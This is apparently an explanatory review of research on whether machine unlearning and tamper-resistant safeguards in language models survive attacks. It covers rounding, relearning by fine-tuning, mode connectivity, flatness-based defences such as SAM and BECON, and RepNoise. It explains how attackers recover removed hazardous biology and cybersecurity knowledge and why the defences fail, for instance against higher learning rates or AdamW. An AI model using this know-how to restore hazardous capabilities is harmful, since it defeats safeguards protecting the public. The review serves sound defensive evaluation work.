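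Larger updates should survive rounding better, so Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material. This reduced recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

Small updates also help an attacker who doesn't use rounding. The original model works and has the knowledge, so the nearest such model is no farther from the unlearned one than unlearning moved the weights.

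A more recent method, from *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), gives mixed results. It looks for the layer at which the model has settled on the answer to be forgotten, which varies by question, and then trains the model so that its internal state at that layer no longer points towards that answer. The paper tests the method on ten TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B and compares the result with a model never trained on those authors. The scores below are p-values from a test of whether the two models behave differently, so a score close to zero is strong evidence that they do.

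| Method | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| LUNAR (steers the model towards refusals) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TULIP withstood rounding to eight bits but lost its lead at four. Kim and colleagues suspect that its update is too narrow to survive coarse rounding. Its score dropped to 0.30, but the score is a p-value, which doesn't measure how much knowledge came back. At 0.30, the test still finds no significant difference from the never-trained model. Pal and colleagues had already warned that this score distinguishes poorly between methods once it is above 0.1. The score also varied a lot between runs, which may be why RMU appears to improve with rounding.

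### Comparing with a model that never knew

Raw accuracy can be misleading. In the TULIP study, the never-trained model had no knowledge of the ten authors but correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers about them, presumably because much of each answer repeats the question or follows a standard phrase. An unlearned model with 61% accuracy on these answers could therefore have forgotten everything. Xu and colleagues lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on their forget set to between 66% and 71%, but without a never-trained model for comparison, it is hard to say whether the model had forgotten nearly everything or hardly anything.

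Recovery after relearning also needs to be compared with that of a model never previously trained on the forget set. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 60% after 50 steps on that set. If the comparison model reaches 58% after the same steps, fast learning explains nearly all of the unlearned model's recovery. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, the unlearned model had kept a great deal of the knowledge. The two models must be similar in size and general training, or the difference may only show that one learns better than the other.

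Such comparisons can change how a method is judged. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that a forgotten class was often easy to recover in image classifiers. However, only some unlearning methods left the class easier to recover than it was in a model retrained without it. The comparison model is easy to produce for invented facts, because a developer can leave them out of the fine-tuning, but for hazardous knowledge from pretraining it requires a second pretraining run on filtered data.

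Perfect unlearning would produce a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the forget set, but an attacker who has that set could still train the model on it. If a never-trained model learns the set in 200 steps, the perfectly unlearned model would recover it in 200 steps too. Slower recovery would require weights that resist training on the forget set as well as lacking the knowledge.

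## Are unlearned models still connected to the models they came from?

Most unlearning methods start from the original weights and change them only slightly. The unlearned model may therefore still lie in the same low-loss region as the original, and further training could easily return it there. Researchers study this using mode connectivity, the finding that low-loss paths can join separately trained networks. Unlearned image classifiers that are connected to the original by a straight low-loss path tend to recover what they forgot. But such a path is weak evidence about how quickly training can undo the unlearning.

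### Paths between separately trained networks

Training the same network twice from different random weights gives two solutions that work about equally well but have very different weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured test error along the straight line between two such solutions, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway along the line, the error of the VGG-16 network reached 90%, which is no better than guessing. The worst errors for two other networks were 80% and 66%.

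A bent path avoided the problem. If w₁ and w₂ are the two solutions and θ is a third setting of the weights, then

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

is a smooth curve that starts at w₁ when t = 0, bends towards θ and ends at w₂ when t = 1. Garipov and colleagues kept both ends fixed and trained only θ. At each step they picked a random t and adjusted θ to lower the loss of the network at that point of the curve. The loss and test error ended up nearly constant from one end to the other. Many such paths exist. For VGG-16, two searches between the same solutions, which were 50 apart, found bends that were 29.6 apart.

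Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They placed a chain of networks between two solutions and moved each one sideways and downhill until the path was nearly flat. In deep networks, the error along the path rose by at most about 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. They conclude that the solutions belong to one connected region rather than separate valleys.

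The toy model with two weights described earlier shows how spare capacity creates such paths. It outputs a·b·x and is right whenever ab = 1, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both solutions. Every path between them crosses a point where a or b is zero and the loss is ½. Now add a second neuron with its own two weights, so that the output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. Starting from the first solution, a₂b₂ can rise gradually from 0 to 1 while b₁ falls from 1 to 0. Then a₁ can change from 1 to −1 without affecting the output. Finally, b₁ can fall to −1 while a₂b₂ returns to 0. The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays at 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero. Draxler and colleagues explain their flat paths with a similar example, in which a spare neuron temporarily replaces others while two neurons swap places.

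### Straight lines and reordered neurons

A straight line is a stricter test, because it leaves nothing to search for. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the barrier between two networks W₁ and W₂ as

barrier = the highest E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) for α between 0 and 1, minus ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where E is the error. If two networks have errors of 8% and 10% and the worst point between them has an error of 40%, the barrier is 31 points. Frankle and colleagues call two networks linearly connected if the barrier is below 2 points.

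"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" describes an experiment in which a network was trained for a while and copied, and each of the two copies then finished training with the data in a different random order. When the copies were made at the very start, error along the straight line between the finished networks' weights rose to the level of guessing in all but the smallest network. This rise disappeared when the copies were made 3% of the way through training for a network on CIFAR-10, or 20% for a larger one on the ImageNet photographs. Training therefore settles on a linearly connected region quite early. An unlearned model branches off only after training has finished, so one would expect it to stay linearly connected to the original unless unlearning pushes it out of that region.

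Some barriers exist only because of the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. In the toy model with two neurons, suppose one network has the weights (1, 1) in its first neuron and (0, 0) in its second, and another has them the other way round. Both have zero loss, but their average has (½, ½) in each neuron and outputs ½x, which gives a loss of ⅛.

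In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) looked for the order of one network's neurons that best matches another's. After reordering, they found no barrier between two separately trained wide networks on CIFAR-10, and the barrier on ImageNet fell by 67%. Failing to find a suitable order is weak evidence that none exists, because a common network like ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orders. They also constructed artificial solutions that no reordering can connect in a straight line without a barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) adds that if reordering generally makes trained networks linearly connected in the way researchers have conjectured, then a chain of straight segments already connects them without reordering.

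### Models that rely on different features

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether connectivity depends on how a model solves its task. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while those trained on the original photographs relied on the objects. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but loss rose along straight paths, even after the team reordered the neurons.

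Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path of low loss connects two models' weights, even after reordering neurons, the models must rely on different features. They support this with a proof for a very simple network and experiments on several image datasets. The conjecture does not rule out linearly connected models that rely on different features, but they regard such cases as mainly theoretical.

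Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to unlearning. The researchers took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept using the box. In one test, 60% of the original training pictures had boxes. After fine-tuning, they replaced each photograph with an unrelated one but left the box in place, and the network still named the class the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

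Lubana and colleagues then designed connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT, which raises the loss partway along the straight line to the original weights. It also trains the network to have similar internal activity with and without the box. CBFT reduced the figure from 83.4% to 8.75%, about chance. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the network to classify plain photographs but left its old shortcut intact, much as unlearning can leave knowledge in a language model.

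### Forgotten photographs that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to unlearning. They chose small image classifiers so that they could retrain one from scratch without the forget set. Their main network was ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and the forget set was 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

They mostly used atypical images, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A network classifies typical images correctly whether or not it has trained on them, so they can't show whether unlearning worked. On atypical airplanes, the network retrained from scratch scored just under 50%, so this was the target for unlearning.

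Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to about 50%, close to that of a network retrained from scratch. They included SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones, and Circuit Breakers, which does the same with internal activity. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both the unlearned and the retrained networks on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the airplanes rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% in the retrained one.

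This comparison rules out fast learning, so the unlearned networks must have retained something from earlier training on the airplanes. The result was similar when the forget set came from all ten classes. Fine-tuning on new images also brought back the forgotten ones, though somewhat less effectively.

Other tests did not detect the surviving knowledge. A simple attack that predicts whether an image was in the training data was right only 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, where chance is 50%. Rounding the weights did not restore knowledge of the forgotten images either, although it can restore unlearned knowledge in language models.

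### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between each unlearned network's weights and the original's, and the accuracy along the straight line between them. SCRUB moved the weights only a short distance, with no barrier (a drop in accuracy) along the line. Methods that resisted the attack better moved the weights further and produced a barrier. One of these was fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

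A barrier also separated the original network from the one retrained from scratch, but this is weak evidence of forgetting. Frankle and colleagues had found barriers between CIFAR-10 networks that started from the same weights and trained on the same data in a different order, so this barrier might have appeared even if the retraining had left out no data.

Siddiqui and colleagues then tested three methods meant to separate the two models. Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 66. Weight distance regularisation trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third method, a version of CBFT, raises the loss at the midpoint between the models.

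Weight distortion and weight distance regularisation resisted the attack best on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten images before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, for different numbers of passes through the data during unlearning.

| Passes of unlearning | Weight decay, before | Weight decay, after | Weight distortion, before | Weight distortion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
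| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Weight distortion worked after a single pass, while weight decay took about a hundred. But the protection reduced general accuracy. After 100 passes and the attack, test accuracy was 89.6% with weight distortion and 92.8% with weight decay.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the gap between the new methods and retraining from scratch was bigger. After fine-tuning on the retain set, the network retrained from scratch scored 63.5% on the forgotten images, compared with 73.9% for weight distance regularisation, 78.9% for weight distortion and 93.4% for SCRUB. Weight distance regularisation stopped working in a larger network, ResNet-34, perhaps because Siddiqui and colleagues had not adjusted its settings. They ran each experiment only once.

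CBFT helps separate the effects of distance and barriers because it produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. It protected the CIFAR-10 network less well than the other two new methods, though it did better on CIFAR-100. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor of resistance.

Distance may predict resistance without causing it. Heavy noise damages everything in the network, and training on the retain set restores only what the network can relearn from that set. Atypical images that the network had to memorise would then stay lost, and the large distance would be a by-product of the damage. Reordering the neurons of the original network would also move its weights a long way, and usually create a barrier on the straight line between the two versions, without removing any knowledge. Distance depends on how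 the weights represent the network, so a defender can't rely on it alone.

The method may also be hard to apply to language models. Siddiqui and colleagues could repair a badly damaged classifier in a few hours by training it on the rest of its data. A language model with comparable damage would probably have to repeat much of its pretraining, and few developers could afford that every time they wanted to remove something.

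### Connections between unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, extended this work to language models. They mostly looked for paths between two unlearned versions of the same original. Since unlearning has two aims, they require two conditions at every point φ(t) of a path from θ₁ to θ₂:

L_retain(φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L_retain(θ₁) + t · L_retain(θ₂)

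L_forget(φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t) · L_forget(θ₁) + t · L_forget(θ₂)

Along the path, the loss on the retain set must not rise above a straight line between its values at the two ends, and the loss on the forget set must not fall below the corresponding line. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a stretch of the path where the unwanted knowledge comes back. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) searches along such a path for the best unlearned image classifier.

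A smooth path is only interesting if the models at its ends have forgotten something, since two identical copies of the original model would also meet both conditions. On a benchmark of news articles and books, Cheng and Amiri found smooth paths between models that had unlearned well when the method was NPO or its variant SimNPO. With gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, some smooth paths joined models that had unlearned badly.

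They also measured how barriers change with model size and forget-set size. Their barrier is the largest amount by which forget-set scores along the path are worse than at the worse endpoint, averaged over several scores. The largest barriers for TOFU's invented authors were as follows.

| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
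| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri report that as the models and forget sets grew, the paths became smoother but the unlearning became worse. In another test, the barrier was 10.3 for a forget set chosen to be easy to unlearn and 18.5 for a hard one, and they suggest that smoothness indicates easy unlearning. Since smoother paths accompanied worse unlearning in one case and easier unlearning in the other, a low barrier alone can't show that unlearning went well.

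The training procedure mattered too. The largest barriers averaged 3.0 between models that differed only in their random seeds, 8.8 when only one model had seen its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one had used an optimiser that takes curvature into account. Cheng and Amiri interpret the higher barriers as a sign of separate basins, but their search may have missed a path with a lower barrier.

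Models on the same smooth path can differ in ways the loss doesn't show. Along one path between models unlearned with RMU, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a privacy leakage score that should be close to zero varied between −100 and +100. A developer who checked only the forgetting scores could pick a model from this path that leaks a lot of information about its training data.

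Cheng and Amiri also examined the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Moving along much of the line had little effect, and most of the forgetting happened in a small part of it. The model stopped reproducing the forget set word for word before it lost the ability to answer questions about it. They summarise this as suppressing first and unlearning later. But each point on the line is a mixture of two finished models, so the order of changes along it need not match the order during training.

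On TOFU, most unlearned models were not linearly connected to a model retrained without the forget set, even when both were about equally useful. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that models without a linear connection work in different ways, which suggests that unlearning works differently from never having learned the material. NPO was the exception, and Cheng and Amiri take its linear connection as a sign that NPO and retraining work in similar ways. But the conjecture doesn't imply that linearly connected models work similarly.

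Finally, they tested whether averaging models along a path makes unlearning last longer. They averaged the weights of two models unlearned with NPO and three evenly spaced points on the path between them. The averaged model scored 21.5% on WMDP, compared with 24.1% for NPO alone. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop does not show that the averaged model forgot more.

The relearning test is more informative. After both models had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned them on general Wikipedia text. The ordinary model quickly recovered the knowledge, while the averaged one recovered it much more slowly. Cheng and Amiri attribute the difference to a smoother loss landscape around the average. They tried only this kind of attack, and an attacker with text about cybersecurity might do better.

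### Does a connection make unlearning reversible?

An unlearned model can be connected to the original and still be hard to restore. Lubana and colleagues state that in a sufficiently large network, a low-loss path joins any two solutions for the same data, even if they rely on different features. This would include the original network and one retrained from scratch, since both do well on the retain set. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set did not lead the retrained network back to the original. Gradient descent has no slope to follow along a path where the loss is constant.

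Finding a curved path also requires the models at both ends. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. started with two trained networks and searched for a path between them, and one of Draxler et al.'s searches took about as much compute as training the network. An attacker would therefore need the original model to run this search, and having the original would make the search unnecessary.

The toy model with two weights shows that even a straight line can mislead in both directions. The original model has weights (1, 1), and three unlearned versions all output zero. As before, the attacker uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

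| Unlearned weights | Loss on the straight line to the original | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Falls all the way from 0.5 to 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Falls all the way from 0.5 to 0 | Never recovers |
| (0, −1) | Rises from 0.5 to 0.63, then falls to 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent never leaves (0, 0), even though the loss falls along the line back to the original. From (0, −1), the loss rises before it falls on the line to the original, but one step leads to (−1, −1), which works just as well. An attacker can use any model that has the knowledge, so a barrier on the line to the original offers no protection if another solution is nearby.

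Training can also be much slower than the lowest path suggests. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a small model stuck in a partial solution. Loss rises by only about 0.003 along the lowest route out, but the time the model took to escape implied a far larger effective barrier. The escape time also grew exponentially as the learning rate fell. Nobody has shown that unlearned language models get stuck like this. If they do, an attack at a low learning rate could fail for a very long time even if the same attack at a higher rate would quickly succeed.

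## Does a flatter solution make unlearning last longer?

Unlearned knowledge seems to return more slowly when unlearning ends in a flat part of the loss landscape, at least if the attacker has little data or uses a low learning rate. This can be true even though optimisation theory predicts that flatter landscapes are easier to train in, because the two claims concern the flatness of different losses along different parts of the attacker's path.

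### Flat minima and new data

Researchers first studied flatness to explain how well a network handles data outside its training set. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima should generalise better because their weights work even when written down imprecisely, which makes the networks simpler in a sense. Two decades later, Keskar and colleagues found that training on large batches of examples tended to end in sharper minima and give worse results on new data.

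One way to see why flatter minima might generalize better is to picture the loss landscape for new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training landscape. If the minimum moves by 0.1, a network's loss rises by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 when the curvature is 1, and by 0.5 when it is 100. This link remains disputed, partly because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing any output.

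Foret and colleagues designed a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find flat minima. It minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, whereas ordinary training minimises the loss at the weights themselves. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) lists several recent unlearning methods that use similar ideas to resist relearning.

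### Training against the worst nearby change

The most direct of these methods comes from Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They treat relearning as a small change δ to the unlearned weights, and train the model so that it would still have forgotten after the worst such change. Let F be the forgetting objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, and R the loss on the retain set. They then solve

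minimise over θ:  [ the highest F(θ + δ) for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ · R(θ)

The radius ρ limits how far the imagined attacker can move the weights. Finding the true worst change at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it by going straight uphill. Each update has two steps:

1. δ = ρ · ∇F(θ) / ‖∇F(θ)‖
2. θ ← θ − η [ ∇F(θ + δ) + λ ∇R(θ) ]

The first step finds the nearby point where the model seems to have recovered most. The second calculates the forgetting gradient at that point but applies it to the original weights. This requires one more gradient calculation per update than ordinary unlearning.

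For small ρ, F(θ + δ) is approximately F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖, so SAM penalises the slope of the forgetting objective as well as its value. Lowering the slope throughout a neighbourhood also lowers the curvature there.

The toy model with two weights, which has the knowledge when ab = 1, shows why a flatter solution might slow relearning. If F = ½(ab)², then F is zero at both (0, 1) and (0, 0), so ordinary unlearning does not favour either point. A weight change of size at most 0.1 can raise F to about 0.005 from (0, 1), but only to 0.0000125 from (0, 0). The worst-case objective is therefore lower at (0, 0), where gradient descent would stay during relearning because the gradient is zero.

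In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) use the same worst-case idea as a constraint. The loss on the forget set must stay above a chosen threshold even after the weight change within the radius that lowers it most. Once the model meets this condition, training can stop pushing it to forget. They caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that process both images and text.

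### How much longer the forgetting lasts

Fan and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn the material behind WMDP-Bio with NPO, then retrained it on random samples from the forget set, averaging over five trials. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forgetting objective:

- Randomised smoothing averages the objective over random weight changes, three at each step.
- A gradient penalty adds the size of the slope to the objective.
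- A curvature penalty adds the amount by which the gradient changes over a short distance.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several versions of the model from late in unlearning.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25% and the original model scored about 64%.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
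| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| With a gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

All five methods slowed recovery, and SAM did best or tied for best after each of the four attacks. But an attack with 60 samples restored about three quarters of what the model with SAM had lost. NPO alone reached 43% accuracy after 20 samples. With SAM, reaching 43% would take about 33 samples if accuracy rose evenly between 20 and 40. This delay is modest, and SAM's advantage over NPO alone was also mostly small when Rosati and colleagues varied the attacker's learning rate.

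The protection also depended on how varied the attacker's data was. With NPO alone, three passes over 20 samples did as much damage as one pass over 60. With SAM added, the three passes over 20 samples raised accuracy to only 41%, compared with 55% for the single pass over 60.

SAM helped other unlearning methods too, some more than others. After relearning on 20 samples, accuracy with gradient difference was 35% with SAM and 55% without it, while accuracy with RMU was 58% with SAM and 61% without it. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Applying SAM's worst-case changes to the first seven layers gave more protection than applying them to those three. RMU preserved more general ability, scoring 57% on MMLU, against 42% for NPO with SAM.

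Choosing the radius involves a trade-off. The original model scored 99.6 for reproducing text from the Harry Potter books word for word, and unlearning reduced that score to zero.

| Radius ρ | Word-for-word score after relearning | Knowledge of the retain set before relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 67.5 | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 70.9 | 37.4 |
| 0.01 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 53.0 | 23.9 |

The smallest radius gave no protection by this measure. Fan and colleagues say that the largest radius disrupts unlearning, but in their figures the model had still forgotten completely before the attack. The largest radius also removed a third of the model's remaining knowledge of the retain set.

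Even the radius they chose, 0.01, is much smaller than the distance that real fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues found that brief training on harmful requests moved a model of similar size by 0.071. AdamW, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first full step. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of only 0.000001, that step moves the model by about 0.08. An attack that trains all the weights therefore leaves the protected region almost at once, so the measured delay must come from flatness that extends beyond that region or from some other effect of SAM.

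Fan and colleagues support the first explanation with plots in which the loss on the forget set changes more gently around the smoothed models. However, the plots follow two random directions, which are weak evidence about the direction an attacker takes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains fragility differently. It finds that unlearning mostly alters the dominant components of a model's internal activity, that relearning easily reverses these changes, and that changes to minor components last longer.

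### Flat and sharp forgetting in image classifiers

Results from image classifiers make it harder to attribute lasting unlearning to flatness. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) tested several unlearning methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, using three forget sets that the network had memorised to different degrees. After unlearning, they retrained each network for one pass over its whole forget set and measured how much its accuracy on that set rose.

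The table gives the average rise in percentage points, with and without a variant of SAM during unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Rate 0.002, without | Rate 0.002, with | Rate 0.004, without | Rate 0.004, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 8.6 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Random labels for forgotten images | 7.1 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 8.3 | 16.1 | 12.7 |

The largest improvement came from Tang and Khanna's Sharp MinMax. It sharpens the landscape in the weights most involved with the forget set and uses SAM to flatten it for the retain set in the remaining weights. Because the method also sharpens, the drop from 13.1 to 8.3 points doesn't establish that flatter solutions make unlearning last longer. Tang and Khanna suggest that the method works by keeping the two sets apart, so that relearning affects mainly the sharp part.

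They had a theoretical reason for sharpening. SAM normally stops a network from memorising noise. They proved that, in a simple two-layer network, SAM loses this benefit on the forget set when unlearning uses gradient ascent, but keeps it on the retain set. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent often led to more forgetting than SAM, while SAM preserved more of the network's accuracy on other data. They concluded that some deliberate overfitting can help remove specific examples.

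Flatness before unlearning did not help either. When Tang and Khanna trained the original network with the SAM variant, the forgotten images came back more strongly in 17 of 18 comparisons. Flatness in the original model is different from flatness in the solution that unlearning reaches, and this result is a reason not to treat flatness in general as protection.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The attacks trained on the forgotten images themselves, and there was no comparison with a network that had never seen them, so part of the rise in accuracy may come from quickly learning the images anew. The average also includes a forget set of typical images on which accuracy was still around 97% after unlearning, so accuracy on that set had little room to rise.

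### Why flattening could also speed up the attack

Gradient descent has to keep its learning rate below about 2/L, where L is the largest curvature, or it overshoots. This limit is behind the doubts about simple flattening in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*. For bowl-shaped losses, the best method that relies on gradients alone is certain to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2LD² / ε) steps

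where D is the distance to the solution. Reducing L to a hundredth cuts this number to a tenth.

For example, suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the attacker uses a learning rate of 1/100. Each step then covers 1% of the remaining distance in the low-curvature direction, and cutting that distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes 459 steps. If flattening lowers the larger curvature to 10, the attacker can use a learning rate of 1/10 and needs only 44 steps.

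The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and here it fell from 100 to 10. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try the opposite of flattening. They train models to have a high condition number for harmful tasks, to slow fine-tuning on those tasks, while trying to leave other tasks unaffected.

Specifying the learning rate resolves part of the conflict with Fan and colleagues. In one dimension, let the attacker's loss be ½h(x − D)², which has curvature h everywhere. At a fixed low learning rate, halving h halves the gradient and roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get close to the minimum at D. But an attacker who can choose the rate sets it to 1/h and reaches D in one step, whatever h is. A defence that looks effective at one learning rate can therefore add no protection when the attacker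 uses the best one.

The two sides also measure different losses. Fan and colleagues flatten the forgetting objective, while the attacker follows the ordinary loss on the relearning text. With NPO, the two can differ a great deal. Let r be the probability that the unlearned model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The gradient of the NPO objective on that text has the size of the attacker's gradient multiplied by

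2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where β is a setting that Fan and colleagues kept between 0.01 and 0.05 in their WMDP experiments. If unlearning has lowered the log probability of a passage by 100 and β is 0.05, then rᵝ is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the factor is about 0.013. The forgetting objective can then look flat although the attacker's loss is some 75 times as steep. SAM slows relearning only to the extent that it also reduces the attacker's own gradient.

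### A plateau and its edge

Flatness near the released weights also leaves the rest of the attacker's route unchanged. Suppose the attacker has to move the weights a distance of 1 along a straight line to restore the knowledge, and the loss falls along that line with a slope of 1. The defender flattens the first 0.1 of the line to a slope of 0.01. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the slope.

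| Learning rate | Steps without a plateau | Steps on the plateau | Steps after leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the model is only halfway across the plateau after 500 steps, and its loss has fallen by 0.0005. A tester who stopped there would probably conclude that the safeguard held. At a rate of 0.1, the attack finishes after 109 steps. At both rates, the plateau makes relearning take about 11 times as many steps, but the whole delay occurs in the first tenth of the route. After that, relearning is as fast as it would be without the plateau.

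The slope rises a hundredfold at the plateau's edge, so the curvature there must be large in magnitude no matter how flat the plateau is. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar effect during unlearning itself. An update that is small overall can be large compared with the flat basin around a particular example, and the loss on that example then rises quickly.

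Optimisers that rescale the gradient weaken the protection further. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so on this line each step would be about the size of the learning rate, whatever the slope. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about 100 steps with or without the plateau. In a real model, a plateau can still slow AdamW, because a very small gradient may be smaller than the random differences between batches, which then send the steps in unhelpful directions.

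Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine a plateau with uneven curvature. They show that a high condition number is not enough to slow fine-tuning, since the loss can still fall quickly where the gradient is large. Their method, BECON, takes a trial step of length ρ down the harmful loss H and penalises the improvement:

H(θ) − H(θ − ρ∇H/‖∇H‖) ≈ ρ‖∇H(θ)‖

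This is the same kind of slope penalty that SAM produces, but on the attacker's loss. A second part of the method raises the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up one-fifth of the data. With only ordinary safety training, the model then gave harmful answers to 23.9% of harmful requests. Adding the condition-number part alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both to 3.7%.

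Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker purely harmful data and more time. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after 5 passes through the data to 3.4% after 10, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 had a similar effect, increasing the share from 1.0% to 34.3%. This is roughly what one would expect if the flat region around the solution is limited in size. They say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

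BECON also slowed relearning in Zephyr-7B. After NPO and relearning on 60 samples, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 63% without BECON and 36% with it. Fan and colleagues also measured 63% for plain NPO, but 55% with SAM, which suggests that BECON protects better than SAM against an attack of this size. Sixty samples is a small attack, though, and the results on Llama-2-7B suggest that a longer one would get past the plateau.

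## How well have safeguards built to resist fine-tuning held up?

No safeguard built to resist fine-tuning has held up well in independent tests. Some slow an attack, usually by tens of training steps, and the best known greatly reduces the model's general ability. All of them prepare the weights before release so that later training on harmful data works poorly, but they rest on different assumptions about how the weights will respond.

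### Replacing knowledge with noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published in 2024, tries to leave the attacker nothing to recover. Each layer of a model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers. RepNoise trains the model until harmful text produces representations that look like random noise. Qi and colleagues write the training loss as

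L_retain − α · L_forget + β · L_noise

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary unlearning. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from a standard bell curve, and α and β set how much each term counts.

The method assumes that weights that produce noise no longer hold the knowledge. This assumption was already doubtful for RMU, a similar method, because removing one direction per layer from the model's activations restored nearly everything RMU had hidden.

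### Making the attack destroy the model

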